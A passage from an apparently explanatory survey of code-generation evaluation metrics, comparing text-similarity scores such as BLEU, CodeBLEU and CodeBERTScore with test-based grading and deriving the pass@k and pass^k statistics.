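ROUGE is similar to BLEU but focuses on recall. CrystalBLEU leaves out the most frequent n-grams, on the grounds that nearly any two programs in the same language share them. RUBY compares graphs of how the parts of each program depend on one another. If it can't build the graphs, it compares syntax trees, and if it can't build those either, it uses edit distance.

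### Embedding scores

An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network assigns to a piece of text, so that pieces used in similar ways get similar numbers. CodeBERTScore, by Zhou and colleagues, uses embeddings from CodeBERT, a language model for code. They trained CodeBERT further on Python, Java, C, C++ and JavaScript, producing a separate version for each language.

The calculation has four steps:

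1. Put the English description in front of the reference and in front of the output, and run each through the network. Every token gets a vector (its list of numbers) that also reflects the tokens around it.
2. Drop the vectors for the description and for punctuation, but keep those for arithmetic operators.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between every remaining output token and every remaining reference token. It is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.
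4. For each output token, take its highest similarity to any reference token, and average these to get precision P. Do the same from the reference's side to get recall R.

The final score is F₁ = 2PR / (P + R), or F₃ = 10PR / (9P + R), which gives recall more weight.

Suppose the reference has the tokens `total` and `x`, and the output has `sum`, `x` and `i`. The similarities here are invented:

| | `total` | `x` |
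|---|---|---|
| `sum` | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| `x` | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| `i` | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The highest values in the rows are 0.9, 1.0 and 0.4, so P is 0.77. The highest in the columns are 0.9 and 1.0, so R is 0.95. That gives an F₁ of 0.85 and an F₃ of 0.93. The output gets nearly full credit for writing `sum` where the reference has `total`, which no token-matching score would give.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a Java method that returns an item's position in a list. One output has the same loop as the reference but returns only whether the item is there, as true or false. The other correctly returns the position but loops through the list with an index. The wrong output has the higher BLEU score, while the correct one has the higher CodeBERTScore.

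An embedding score is harder to reproduce than the others because it depends on which network, and which layer of it, supplies the vectors. In tests on translated versions of HumanEval, Zhou and colleagues used layer 7 for Java and layer 11 for JavaScript. They also say that the ranking of outputs matters more than the score itself, so a CodeBERTScore of 0.85 doesn't mean that a program is 85% right.

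### How exact match understates quality

Exact match rejects correct programs for a handful of reasons, most of which the running example can show:

- **Different names.** The copy with `v` in place of `s` fails.
- **Different order.** Two independent lines can swap places, and so can the two sides of an `and`, usually without changing the result.
- **A different algorithm.** B walks through the list once, while the reference sorts it.
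- **A different library call.** `heapq.nlargest(2, set(xs))[-1]` uses one of Python's standard modules to find the two largest distinct values and takes the last of them. It does the job for any list that has two.
- **A different reading of the description.** D makes no provision for short lists.

A longer program is more likely to differ from the reference in at least one of these ways. On HumanEval, whose tasks are single functions, Naik found that GPT-4 reproduced the reference exactly on 5.5% of tasks and passed the tests on 66.5%. Weak tests are very unlikely to explain this 61-point gap.

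Exact match can rank systems unfairly because it penalizes those that have learned the benchmark's preferred way of writing queries less than others. The students who wrote Spider's queries followed a protocol that had them all choose the same pattern when several equivalent queries were possible. This made exact match more reasonable, but it also gave an advantage to any system trained on Spider's examples.

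Ascoli and colleagues measured the effect on two systems. CodeS, a model trained on Spider, returned the right result on 83.5% of the development questions, and C3, which prompts ChatGPT without showing it any examples from Spider, did so on 79.8%. On exact set match they scored 79.4% and 46.9%, which widened the gap from about 4 points to more than 32. Applying the 26 rewriting rules reduced it to about 17. Part of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in correctness, since C3 also wrote more incorrect queries that happened to return the right result on the one database used.

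Across seven systems on Spider's evaluation set, estimated false rejections by exact set match ranged from 3.2% to 17.5%. On BIRD, which has more complicated queries, the range for five systems was 20.7% to 28.9%. Much of the problem on BIRD arises because the standard grading script can't parse many of the queries and counts those as wrong. One system returned the right result on 50.1% of BIRD's questions but scored 8.0% on exact set match.

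### How exact match overstates quality

When a reference is wrong, like some Klopfenstein and colleagues found in BIRD, a system is rewarded for making the same mistake. A system trained on the same annotators' work may well pick up their habitual errors.

Even if each answer is marked correctly, a score can also mislead about the system when the test repeats answers from the training data, as happened with the older collections of database questions. ATIS, which covers flights, has 5,280 questions but only 947 distinct queries, and Advising, which covers university courses, has 3,898 questions but only 208 distinct queries. Annotators had written several phrasings of each question, and researchers then split the questions at random between training and testing. The same query therefore appeared in both sets, and a system could score well by recognising which known query to reuse.

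Finegan-Dollak and colleagues (2018) divided such collections by query, so that no query appeared in both parts. According to Yu and colleagues' summary of the results, simple template-filling systems had done even better than the neural networks under the old split, and all the leading systems performed much worse under the new one.

Yu and colleagues saw something similar on Spider itself. When questions about the same database could appear in both training and testing, their best system had an exact-match score of 33.0%. When the test databases were all new, the same system got 8.2%, and the best score by any system was 12.4%. On ATIS and GeoQuery, a set of questions about US geography, published systems had been scoring above 80%. (Modern language models raise a related problem, since they may have memorised a benchmark's solutions from the web.)

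Finally, the looser forms of exact match count some wrong queries as correct. Exact set match as Yu and colleagues defined it ignores constants, so for the question about customers in Leeds, it would accept a query with `city = 'Paris'`. Yu and colleagues chose this deliberately, because systems in 2018 struggled to get even the structure of a query right and because they thought users could supply the values themselves.

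Ascoli and colleagues found further gaps in the grading script:

- It never compares join conditions, which specify how the rows of two tables correspond. A query that matches each dog's breed code against the *name* of a breed counts as correct.
- It notices the keyword `DISTINCT`, which removes duplicates, only inside functions such as `COUNT`. `SELECT name` therefore matches `SELECT DISTINCT name`.
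- It ignores the number after `LIMIT`, so a query for the latest two dates matches a query for the latest one.

The missing `DISTINCT` is the same fault as the missing `set` in output C.

Ascoli and colleagues put the false acceptance rate of exact set match on Spider at between 2.8% and 6.1%, even with the optional checks on constants and `DISTINCT` turned on. Published Spider results are normally computed with both checks off. The script's omissions may also affect what systems learn. For example, random join conditions would score as well as correct ones, so a developer who tunes a system to this score has no reason to get them right.

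### Where these scores are still in use

For whole functions and larger tasks, tests have mostly replaced text scores. Where text scores are still reported, they often supplement the tests. In *CodeForge-MA*, Gu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report CodeBLEU alongside pass@1, the share of programs that pass all the tests on the first attempt. They tracked CodeBLEU because it changes smoothly, whereas pass@1 is hard to interpret early in training, when few programs pass. They never used CodeBLEU to choose between models.

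Exact match and edit similarity have remained more common in line completion, where an editor suggests the rest of the line a programmer is typing. RepoBench and CrossCodeEval, two benchmarks from 2023, score completions this way, and in 2025 the software company JetBrains reported exact-match scores on RepoBench for its completion model Mellum. A single line such as `for x in xs:` can't run or even parse on its own. The surrounding code also determines most of the names and leaves few sensible ways to finish the line, so a correct completion is much more likely than a correct function to match the reference exactly.

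For suggested edits, exact match has an advantage over scores that give partial credit. A bug fix usually changes a few tokens in a long function, so a system can return the faulty function untouched and still share nearly all its text with the reference. In a bug-fixing test by Ren and colleagues, one system had a BLEU score of 90.35 out of 100 but matched the reference fix on 3% of tasks. Exact match works well when a task has only one right output, which Ren and colleagues note is usually true of bug fixing. Gu and colleagues define a score of this kind for repairs, which compares the system's edit with the reference edit.

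The same reasoning applies to small special-purpose languages, such as a company's own configuration format. These languages may have no testing tools, and a request may have only one or two normal answers. A grader can then list all the valid answers and accept a match with any of them.

Exact match is also quick to compute and needs no sandbox. It gives the same result on any computer, even years later, whereas tests of a large project can fail because a library has changed since they were written. A team checking whether today's version of a completion model is worse than yesterday's may find a quick, repeatable score more useful than a better one that takes hours.

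Edit similarity can also be justified as an estimate of how much editing the programmer still has to do, which is how Naik uses it. Code that fails its tests can still save time if it needs only a small correction. The 0.88 for output C is sensible as such an estimate, since a programmer who spots the mistake can fix it by adding three tokens. But output B gets 0.10 even though it needs no repair, because the score measures the distance to one particular answer rather than to the nearest correct one.

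## Studies that test text scores against execution and human judgment

A text score is only worth using if better code tends to score higher. Researchers have tested this by comparing text scores with whether the programs pass their tests and with the grades programmers give them. The results depend heavily on whether they compare whole systems or single programs.

### Agreement over whole systems

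Ren and colleagues tested their metric CodeBLEU, which combines BLEU with comparisons of syntax trees and data flow, on three tasks: writing Java methods from descriptions, translating Java into C#, and fixing bugs in Java. Each task had three or four systems. Ten people who knew both languages rated each system's outputs for 50 inputs on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good), and the automatic scores came from 500 inputs. The team computed the correlation between the systems' average scores and their average ratings. A correlation of 1 means the systems would lie on a rising straight line if plotted by score and rating, and 0 means no linear relation.

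| Task | Systems | BLEU | Exact match | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java from descriptions | 4 | 0.967 | 0.912 | 0.977 |
| Java to C# | 4 | 0.940 | 0.968 | 0.970 |
| Bug fixing | 3 | 0.923 | 0.999 | 0.979 |

All nine figures are above 0.9, even those for exact match, so the table gives little reason to prefer CodeBLEU. When systems differ as much in quality as these did, almost any score that improves with quality will correlate strongly with the ratings. With only four systems, a lead of 0.977 over 0.967 means very little, and the syntax-tree comparison alone reached 0.985 on the same task. One of the four "systems" for translation was a group of human experts, whose translations matched the reference exactly only 63.5% of the time.

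A bigger problem with using such figures to judge single programs is that averages hide the differences between programs. Suppose three systems pass the tests on 40%, 50% and 60% of tasks, and their average text scores are 30, 40 and 50. Across the three systems, the correlation between average score and pass rate is 1. Suppose also that within each system the score is unrelated to correctness, and that single programs' scores scatter around their system's average with a standard deviation of 20 points. Over all the single programs, the correlation between score and passing is then about 0.06. The better systems might score higher only because they write in a more conventional style, which would not help identify which of their programs work.

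### Right and wrong answers to the same task

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing one system's answers to one problem at a time. They had Codex write many answers to each HumanEval problem, ran the tests, and plotted the BLEU scores of the passing and failing answers separately. The distributions overlapped substantially, and failing programs often scored higher than passing ones. A failing program is certainly not equivalent to the reference, so overly strict tests don't explain the overlap. They published charts for four randomly chosen problems and gave no overall figure, so the study shows that the overlap exists but not how large it usually is.

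BLEU can also mislead when it is used to compare groups of problems. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 problems from programming practice and contest sites, with more than 130,000 tests. The best model they tested solved 3.9% of the introductory problems, 0.57% of the interview-level ones and none of the competition ones. They found that BLEU sometimes rose as accuracy fell. *User Centric Evaluation of Code Generation Tools* (2024) quotes their findings that BLEU increased as the problems got harder, even though the models did worse on them, and that weaker models sometimes matched or beat stronger ones on BLEU. One possible reason for the increase is that solutions to contest problems share a lot of routine code, such as the lines that read the input.

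### How large a gap between two systems has to be

*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) examined how to interpret a difference between two systems' scores, such as when a paper reports a BLEU score of 30 for its new system and 29 for an older one. Neither of the studies above addresses this question. The paper covered six scores: BLEU, CodeBLEU, ChrF, RUBY, ROUGE-L (which looks for the longest sequence of tokens that the two texts share in order) and METEOR (a translation score that also penalises matches in scattered places).

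The study used two datasets. For CoNaLa, the collection of short Python snippets, it took five systems' answers to 472 requests. Programmers graded each answer from 0 ("not at all helpful") to 4 ("solves the problem"), without knowing whether it came from a system or from the reference set. Each answer received about 4.5 grades on average. The paper gives the number of graders as 12 in its introduction and 16 in its methods section. For Hearthstone, the game-card dataset, four graders marked every output of two systems on 66 cards.

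This is how the five CoNaLa systems did, with the grades converted to a scale of 0 to 100. TranX is a family of models trained on the dataset.

| System | Programmers' grade | BLEU | ChrF | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa baseline | 8.7 | 12.4 | 17.5 | 31.0 |
| TranX | 26.7 | 28.6 | 28.3 | 33.0 |
| TranX, more training data | 35.2 | 31.5 | 31.1 | 34.1 |
| TranX, more data and reranking | 40.1 | 33.1 | 32.7 | 34.3 |
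| Codex | 59.9 | 33.0 | 42.8 | 46.6 |

The programmers graded Codex almost 20 points higher than the best version of TranX, but their BLEU scores are about the same. Codex had seen only three examples from CoNaLa, while TranX had trained on thousands, so BLEU may well have the same bias that exact set match showed on Spider. CodeBLEU does score Codex higher than the other four systems, but its scores for those four span only about 3 points, while their grades from the programmers range from 9 to 40.

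Five systems make only ten pairs, too few to work out how large a gap between two text scores must be to be reliable. Evtikhiev and Sokolov therefore created synthetic systems by taking a real system's answers and replacing between 1% and 30% of them with better or worse answers from the other systems. This gave more than 3,000 pairs on CoNaLa. For each pair, they redrew the test set at random 1,000 times and counted a difference as real if it held with 95% confidence. They did this once with the text score and once with the programmers' grades, then checked whether the two results agreed.

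The table gives the share of CoNaLa pairs on which they disagreed. The middle columns cover only pairs that the text score distinguished. The last column also includes pairs it rated as ties.

| Score | Gap of 2–5 points | Gap of 5–10 points | Gap over 10 points | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 15.1% | 12.0% | 0.6% | 18.0% |
| CodeBLEU | 9.4% | 5.8% | 0% | 16.5% |
| RUBY | 21.0% | 4.7% | 0% | 19.2% |
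| METEOR | 14.8% | 9.3% | 0% | 14.2% |
| ROUGE-L | 12.0% | 3.7% | 0% | 10.7% |
| ChrF | 16.2% | 2.8% | 0% | 8.5% |

For CoNaLa, the paper recommends not trusting a difference of less than five points, but larger differences can also mislead. Above five points, only ChrF, ROUGE-L and RUBY agreed with the programmers at least 95% of the time, and a BLEU difference of five to ten points was misleading in about one case in eight. The scores were less reliable still when they showed no significant difference between two systems, since the programmers did find one in 65% to 86% of those cases.

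For Hearthstone, the recommended minimum gap is two points, but this threshold also fails for BLEU, whose scores didn't match the graders' judgments on about a quarter of the pairs with larger gaps. The Hearthstone result is weaker evidence because all the synthetic systems there came from two real ones that the graders couldn't reliably tell apart.

CodeBLEU and RUBY, the two scores made for code, did no better overall than those borrowed from translation, contrary to Ren and colleagues' findings. Most CoNaLa answers are only one line long, though, which gives CodeBLEU little structure to compare. Evtikhiev and Sokolov recommended ChrF as the standard text score but said the field still needed a better one.

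They also questioned averaging text scores at all. One CoNaLa request is to join the strings in `['a', 'b', 'c']`. The baseline system's answer, `set(['a','b','b'])`, gets the list wrong and doesn't join anything, yet it has a BLEU score of 48. A system that always wrote answers like this would average about the same as one that was perfect on nearly half the tasks and scored zero on the rest, though most people would prefer the second system.

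### Whether embeddings do better

Zhou and colleagues proposed CodeBERTScore as a better score. It compares pieces of code using vectors from a neural network. They tested it on single programs, reusing the CoNaLa grades. Their main statistic was Kendall's tau, which is the share of program pairs that two measurements rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. CodeBERTScore reached 0.52, against 0.47 for ChrF, 0.37 for BLEU and 0.35 for CodeBLEU. Leaving ties aside, a tau of 0.52 means that the score ranked about 76% of pairs in the same order as the programmers did, and 0.37 means about 69%. These figures call for some caution because Evtikhiev and Sokolov had declined to analyse single programs with the same grades, citing earlier work suggesting that such an analysis needs about 15 grades per item.

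Zhou and colleagues compared the scores with test results using Codex's answers to HumanEval in four programming languages. CodeBERTScore and METEOR, a translation score from the 2000s that needs no model of code, correlated with correctness almost equally well in three of them. METEOR was slightly ahead in Java (0.558 against 0.553) and JavaScript (0.324 against 0.319), while CodeBERTScore was slightly ahead in Python (0.422 against 0.418) and had a larger lead in C++. These results only partly support the paper's claim that CodeBERTScore correlates with correctness better than all existing scores.

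Naik then repeated the comparison on ten models, including GPT-4, and two benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. Across individual programs, CodeBERTScore correlated at 0.16 with passing the tests, slightly below plain edit similarity at 0.19. The two papers used different statistics and models, so the 0.16 doesn't directly contradict the earlier figures, but it is far too low for CodeBERTScore to replace tests.

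CodeBERTScore correlated strongly with edit similarity (tau = 0.72), so it seems to measure mostly how much the text resembles the reference, even though it uses a neural network. Its scores were also high for nearly all the code, with an average of 0.79. On HumanEval, one version of CodeLLaMA passed the tests on 1.8% of tasks and had a CodeBERTScore of 0.71, while StarChat2 passed on 36.6% and scored 0.50.

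In the same paper's data, edit similarity correlates with correctness much more strongly across systems than across single programs. The averages in Naik's tables give a correlation between edit similarity and pass rate across the ten models of about 0.85 on HumanEval and 0.81 on MBPP. Across single programs from the same models on the same tasks, the correlation is the 0.19 already mentioned. For BLEU, the correlation across the ten models on HumanEval is 0.96, comparable to the highest in the CodeBLEU paper. A researcher who has only the averages could easily believe that text similarity is a good test of correctness.

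### Errors in grading database queries

Database queries can be studied more exactly because a program can generate any number of test inputs. Zhong and colleagues built test suites of random databases designed to distinguish each reference query from similar ones. They used these suites to re-grade 21 systems that other researchers had submitted to the Spider leaderboard, with accuracies from below 40% to above 70% on 1,034 questions. The re-grading showed how often the two usual grading methods, exact set match and running the query on the single database that comes with Spider, had been wrong.

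To make the comparison fair, the team repaired the bug that made Spider's official script ignore join conditions. Exact set match on Spider also ignores constants, so they tried every way of putting the reference's constants into the system's query and accepted the query if any version passed. To check the test suites, they examined by hand 100 random queries that the suites accepted and exact set match rejected. All 100 were equivalent to the reference. The researcher who built the suites received the systems' queries only afterwards, so the suites couldn't have been tailored to those queries.

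| | Average over 21 systems | Worst system |
|---|---|---|
| Exact set match: correct queries rejected | 2.6% | 8.1% |
| Exact set match: wrong queries accepted | 0.5% | 2.0% |
| One database: wrong queries accepted | 6.5% | 9.0% |

The paper's abstract gives the first average as 2.5%, and its text gives the last figure as 8%. Error rates rose with question difficulty. On Spider's "hard" questions, exact set match wrongly rejected up to 12.1% of one system's queries. On its "extra hard" questions, checking queries on a single database wrongly accepted 11.0% of them on average and 17.6% at worst.

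Many of the falsely rejected queries are ordinary variations on the reference. For example, one reference query finds the latest transcript date by sorting the dates in descending order and keeping the first, while a system used `SELECT MAX(transcript_date)`. The two differ only if the table is empty. Another common case is a query that includes a second table it doesn't need, which is wasteful but returns the right answer.

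Exact set match had a false rejection rate of 2.6%, but the errors fell unevenly across systems. It scored one system, which was right on 61% of questions, 8 points too low and ranked five less accurate systems above it. Checking on a single database made larger errors, but it inflated most systems' scores by a similar amount and so changed their ranking less. Its rank correlation (tau) with the test suites was 0.98 over all questions, compared with 0.91 for exact set match. Both rankings were less reliable on difficult questions, where tau fell to 0.82 for the single database on extra hard questions and to about 0.74 for exact set match on hard ones.

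With the join bug left in, the official script did much worse. Its tau was 0.40 over all questions and 0.20 on the extra hard ones. A tau of 0.40 means the script ordered only about 70% of pairs of systems the same way as the test suites did, compared with 50% by chance. Researchers were using this script at the time to decide which system was the state of the art.

Zhong and colleagues expected exact set match to get worse as systems improved and wrote more complicated queries. That seems to have happened, because even the lowest false rejection rate that Ascoli and colleagues estimated on Spider four years later was above the 2.6% average in the earlier study.

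Better grading takes more computer time. There are 42 test databases per question on average, and running all the reference queries on them took 75 minutes on one processor, compared with 1.2 minutes on the original databases. That is a short time for a benchmark result, but perhaps too long for a check that a developer repeats thousands of times during training. A single randomly generated database may be enough for such uses, since the team found that it would have led to the same verdicts on all 21 systems, though they still recommended the full suites.

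### Code that fails but is easy to repair

All these studies of correctness treat a failed program as worthless, but a programmer may not. Evtikhiev and Sokolov describe a request to remove the empty values from a dictionary, Python's structure for storing labelled values. One answer does roughly that but won't run because it has an extra bracket. Another just lists all the values. Both fail any test, but a programmer could fix the first in a moment.

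Dibia, Fourney and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, recruited 49 professional programmers from a large technology company and analysed the answers of 46. For each of 12 HumanEval tasks, the programmers saw the tests, the reference solution and one program written by a model. They judged whether the program did the same as the reference, then how useful it would be as a starting point, then how much effort it would take to correct. The programs came from five models, three of them versions of Codex.

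The programmers rated 75 of the 77 programs that passed the tests as at least "somewhat useful", but they also gave that rating to 90 of the 213 that failed (42%). One of these failed programs was meant to count the even and odd digits of a number but didn't work on negative numbers. Adding a call to `abs`, which drops the minus sign, fixed it.

Usefulness had a correlation of 0.94 with how little effort the programmers thought a repair would take, and 0.87 with how correct they thought the program was. Among the automatic measurements, passing the tests predicted usefulness best, at 0.62, followed by edit similarity at 0.48 and BLEU at 0.36. Dibia and colleagues then combined the first two:

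combined score = min(1, pass + edit similarity)

where pass is 1 if the program passes all its tests and 0 otherwise. A correct program gets full marks however little it resembles the reference, and a failed one gets partial credit for resemblance. The correlation with usefulness rose to 0.70. In the running example, output B, the correct loop, would go from 0.10 to 1, and output C, which lacks `set`, would keep its 0.88.

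The team deliberately picked many tasks on which passing and similarity disagreed, so failed programs that resemble the reference are overrepresented, and the 42% does not estimate how often failed code is useful in general. The programmers also had a correct solution to look at while they rated the code, and nobody timed an actual repair. Someone without the reference might take much longer to notice that negative numbers caused the failure.

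Edit similarity is also a rather poor measure of effort. Its correlation with the programmers' effort ratings was 0.48, compared with 0.62 for passing the tests. This weakens Naik's proposal to use CodeBERTScore as a measure of editing effort, which was based on how closely it follows edit similarity. Partial credit also makes more sense when a programmer reads each suggestion than when an agent's code is used without review, in which case a score of 0.88 for a wrong program is far too generous.

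### Newer models

Studies from 2025 and 2026 reach the same conclusion about correctness as earlier ones. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) calls pass@k the de facto standard and says that CodeBLEU fails to assess functional correctness.

*CONCUR* (2026) tested this again on 23 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The 115 tasks require concurrent Java programs, which run several threads of work at once. Such a program may work on one run and freeze on the next, depending on which thread gets ahead, so ordinary tests can easily miss a fault. *CONCUR* therefore used a model checker, which systematically explores the different orders in which the threads can run. The study compared the checker's results with scores from a version of CodeBLEU that kept only the syntax-tree and data-flow parts, which are supposed to capture meaning.

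Passing programs had a somewhat higher median score, 0.536, but the scores of passing and failing programs overlapped substantially. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Passed on first attempt | CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 0.576 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.8% | 0.579 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 0.574 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.6% | 0.514 |
| Zephyr 7B | 3.5% | 0.531 |

Zephyr, a small older model whose programs mostly didn't compile, scored higher on CodeBLEU than Llama, which solved half the tasks. Among the three strongest models, pass rates differ by 11 points but CodeBLEU scores differ by only half a point out of 100, and the top two models switch places. Across all 23 models, the published averages for CodeBLEU and pass rate have a correlation of about 0.72, well below the 0.98 that Ren and colleagues found with four systems. Most of that correlation comes from the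 difference between strong models and very weak ones.

The model checker also misses some errors. It detects faults such as deadlocks, where threads wait for each other forever, but doesn't check that the program computes the right thing. The researchers read 115 of the programs that had passed and found that 9 were wrong. This 8% error rate could slightly blur the difference between the groups, but it can't explain the result for Zephyr.

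Text similarity has done better at matching expert opinion of code in a specialised language. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) compared models of different sizes at writing driving scenarios in Scenic, a language for describing scenes in a simulator, and had experts rate the results. Over the whole dataset, edit similarity correlated with the ratings more strongly than any other single score did, and significantly more strongly than BLEU or CrystalBLEU. The scores were poor predictors of the ratings for individual files.

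## Running the code: unit tests and the pass@k statistic

In 2021, most researchers still graded generated code by its text. Chen and colleagues argued that functions written from English descriptions should instead be run against tests, mainly because programmers already judge code this way. A team usually adds new code to a project only after it passes tests.

### How a grader reaches a verdict

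The grader gives the model the description and cuts the function out of whatever comes back. Codex tended to keep writing after it had finished, so Chen and colleagues stopped it as soon as a new line began with `def`, `class`, `if`, `print` or a comment sign. The grader then adds the hidden tests. For "return the second largest distinct value in a list", they might look like this:

```python
def check(f):
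    assert f([1, 2, 3]) == 2
    assert f([4]) is None
    assert f([5, 5, 3]) == 3
```

Here `f` is the model's function, and `assert` stops the program with an error if the statement after it is false.

Next, the grader runs the function and the tests together in a sandbox. Chen and colleagues built their sandbox with gVisor, a program that stands between the code and the computer's operating system, and added firewall rules to block network connections.

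The grader also needs a time limit, since a program stuck in an infinite loop would never finish. Chen and colleagues allowed three seconds on the contest problems in APPS. A limit like this rejects some programs that are correct but slow, which is reasonable here because contests have time limits too. With 1,000 attempts per problem, Codex solved 25.0% of the introductory APPS problems. Including programs that timed out on some tests but failed none raises the figure to 27.8%.

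A program passes only if it gets through every test in time.

### HumanEval, MBPP and APPS

The 164 HumanEval problems vary widely in difficulty. A single attempt by Codex had a 0.9 chance of passing the simple `incr_list` task. The chance was 0.17 for a function that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for one that unscrambles text whose letters have been rotated in groups of three. Across the benchmark, Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first attempt. GPT-J, an open model of the time, solved 11.4%, and GPT-3 solved none.

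HumanEval no longer separates the best models. Anthropic reported 92% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, which leaves about 13 problems unsolved, and some of the programs counted as correct may be wrong and have passed only because the tests were weak.

Google researchers released MBPP (Mostly Basic Python Problems) in the same year as HumanEval. It has 974 short exercises with three tests each. The usual prompt includes the tests, because the one-sentence descriptions often don't give the function's name or the form of its inputs. This avoids some unfair failures, but the tests are no longer hidden from the model. Scores on MBPP are also close to the maximum. In July 2024, Meta reported 88.6% for its Llama 3.1 405B model on a cleaned-up version.

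The problems in APPS require whole programs that read input and print a result. Each description includes three worked examples, and the grader runs further tests. Half of the problems are set aside for testing. Codex solved 4.1% of the introductory problems and 0.02% of the competition problems with one attempt at each. Developers now rarely report APPS scores and instead use newer collections of contest problems such as LiveCodeBench.

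### Tests on a whole code base

SWE-bench applies the same idea to changes in an existing project. Suppose a project contains output C, the version without `set`, and a user files an issue reporting that `second_largest([5, 5, 3])` returns 5. The maintainers put `set` back and add a test on [5, 5, 3]. The new test is a fail-to-pass test, and the older ones on [1, 2, 3] and [4], which passed before and after the fix, are pass-to-pass tests. A patch that made the function return 3 for every list would pass the new test but fail the two older ones.

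To test a system's patch, the grader starts with a fresh copy of the project from before the human fix, inside a container, a packaged environment with the right version of every library. It applies the patch, puts the maintainers' versions of the test files in place, runs the tests and reads the log. The task counts as resolved only if all the tests of both kinds pass, so a patch that fixes the bug but breaks one old feature gets the same score as an empty patch.

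*The End of Code Review* (2026) traces SWE-bench scores from about 1.7% for GPT-4, when a search tool picked the files it read, to 12.5% for SWE-agent, which let a model open files and run commands. The best systems passed 50% by late 2024 and 70% by late 2025. The first two figures are for the full SWE-bench, but the 50% is for SWE-bench Verified, which leaves out tasks that reviewers found unfair. Part of what the paper treats as one continuous rise therefore comes from the change of tasks.

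Newer benchmarks of the same type leave more room for improvement. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) ran 100 tasks from several of them as interactive sessions. The best scores were 80.8% on tasks from SWE-bench Pro, 57.9% on SWE-bench-Live and 57.1% on DeepSWE, each from a different model. The study counts a task as failed if the grader hit an error or the agent never ran the task, so some scores may be too low.

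### Deriving pass@k

Each attempt at a task has some probability p of passing, and the chance that at least one of k independent attempts passes is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Researchers don't know p, so they have to estimate this quantity from a limited number of attempts. The original method, which Chen and colleagues trace to a 2019 paper by Kulal and others, was to generate k programs per task and check whether any of them passed. Its estimates are right on average but very noisy, because each task contributes a single yes or no.

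It is better to generate more programs than k. Suppose a model makes n attempts at a task and c of them pass. There are C(n, k) ways to choose k of the n attempts, where C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k things one can pick from n. A group contains no success only if all k come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such groups. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

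pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If there are fewer than k failures, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all tasks.

If a model generates 10 programs for a problem and 3 pass the tests (n = 10, c = 3), 7 fail. Of the 45 possible pairs of programs, 21 contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.53. Of the 252 possible sets of five, 21 contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

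A tempting shortcut is to estimate p as c/n and plug it into the first formula:

| n = 10, c = 3 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting groups | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Plug-in, 1 − (1 − c/n)^k | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.83 |

The plug-in estimate of pass@5 is too low on average. When p = 0.3, the true pass@5 is 0.83, and the plug-in gives that value if 3 of 10 attempts pass. But a model with p = 0.3 sometimes passes once in 10 attempts and sometimes five times. The low results pull the estimate down more than the high ones raise it, because pass@5 rises more slowly as p increases. Over many repetitions with n = 10, the plug-in estimate averages 0.76, while the group-counting estimate averages the true 0.83.

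For any particular group of k attempts, chosen in advance, the probability that they all fail is (1 − p)^k. The second method averages the outcome over all possible groups. Since each group has the same expected value, the average does too, so the estimate is right on average. Using all the groups instead of one also removes much of the noise in the original method.

Chen and colleagues attribute the plug-in estimate's bias to drawing the k programs with replacement, which lets the same failed program count twice. The bias shrinks as n grows but was still visible when n was more than five times k. Two laboratories could therefore report different scores for the same model only because one had generated more programs.

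They used n = 200 and values of k up to 100. C(200, 100) has 59 digits, so their code computes an equivalent product instead:

1 − (1 − k/(n − c + 1)) × (1 − k/(n − c + 2)) × … × (1 − k/n)

For the example with k = 5, this is 1 − (3/8 × 4/9 × 5/10), which again gives 0.92.

Averaging over tasks has to come after calculating pass@k for each task. The three HumanEval problems with success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 have pass@10 values of 1.00, 0.84 and 0.05, which average 0.63. Averaging the probabilities first gives 0.36, and putting that into the formula gives 0.99, because the average replaces the nearly impossible problem's 0.005 with 0.36. For the same reason, nobody can work out a model's pass@10 from its published pass@1.

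### One success, or success every time

The statistic pass^k is the probability that all k attempts pass. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), it comes from τ-bench, a benchmark of agents that talk to users and operate software for them. The same counting argument gives the formula:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

With 3 successes in 10 attempts, 3 of the 45 pairs contain only successes, so pass^2 is 0.07, against 0.53 for pass@2.

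For the same model and task, pass@k suits users who can check every attempt and lose little by discarding a bad one, while pass^k suits those who have to rely on every attempt, such as a company that runs an agent each night with nobody reading the result. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats a single attempt as a third case, for which pass@1 is the right measure.

The choice of k can reverse a ranking. Suppose model X always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others, while model Y has a 40% chance of solving any task on each independent attempt. X scores higher on pass@1, with 50% to Y's 40%, but Y scores higher on pass@2, with 64% to X's 50%.

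| | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model Y | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

Real models fall between these extremes. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each set-up. Devstral-2, a large open model from the French company Mistral, had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. The smaller model DeepSWE-preview (not to be confused with the DeepSWE benchmark) scored 34.4%, 52.9% and 15.5% on the same measures. Its rate of solving a task in all five attempts was less than half its single-attempt rate.

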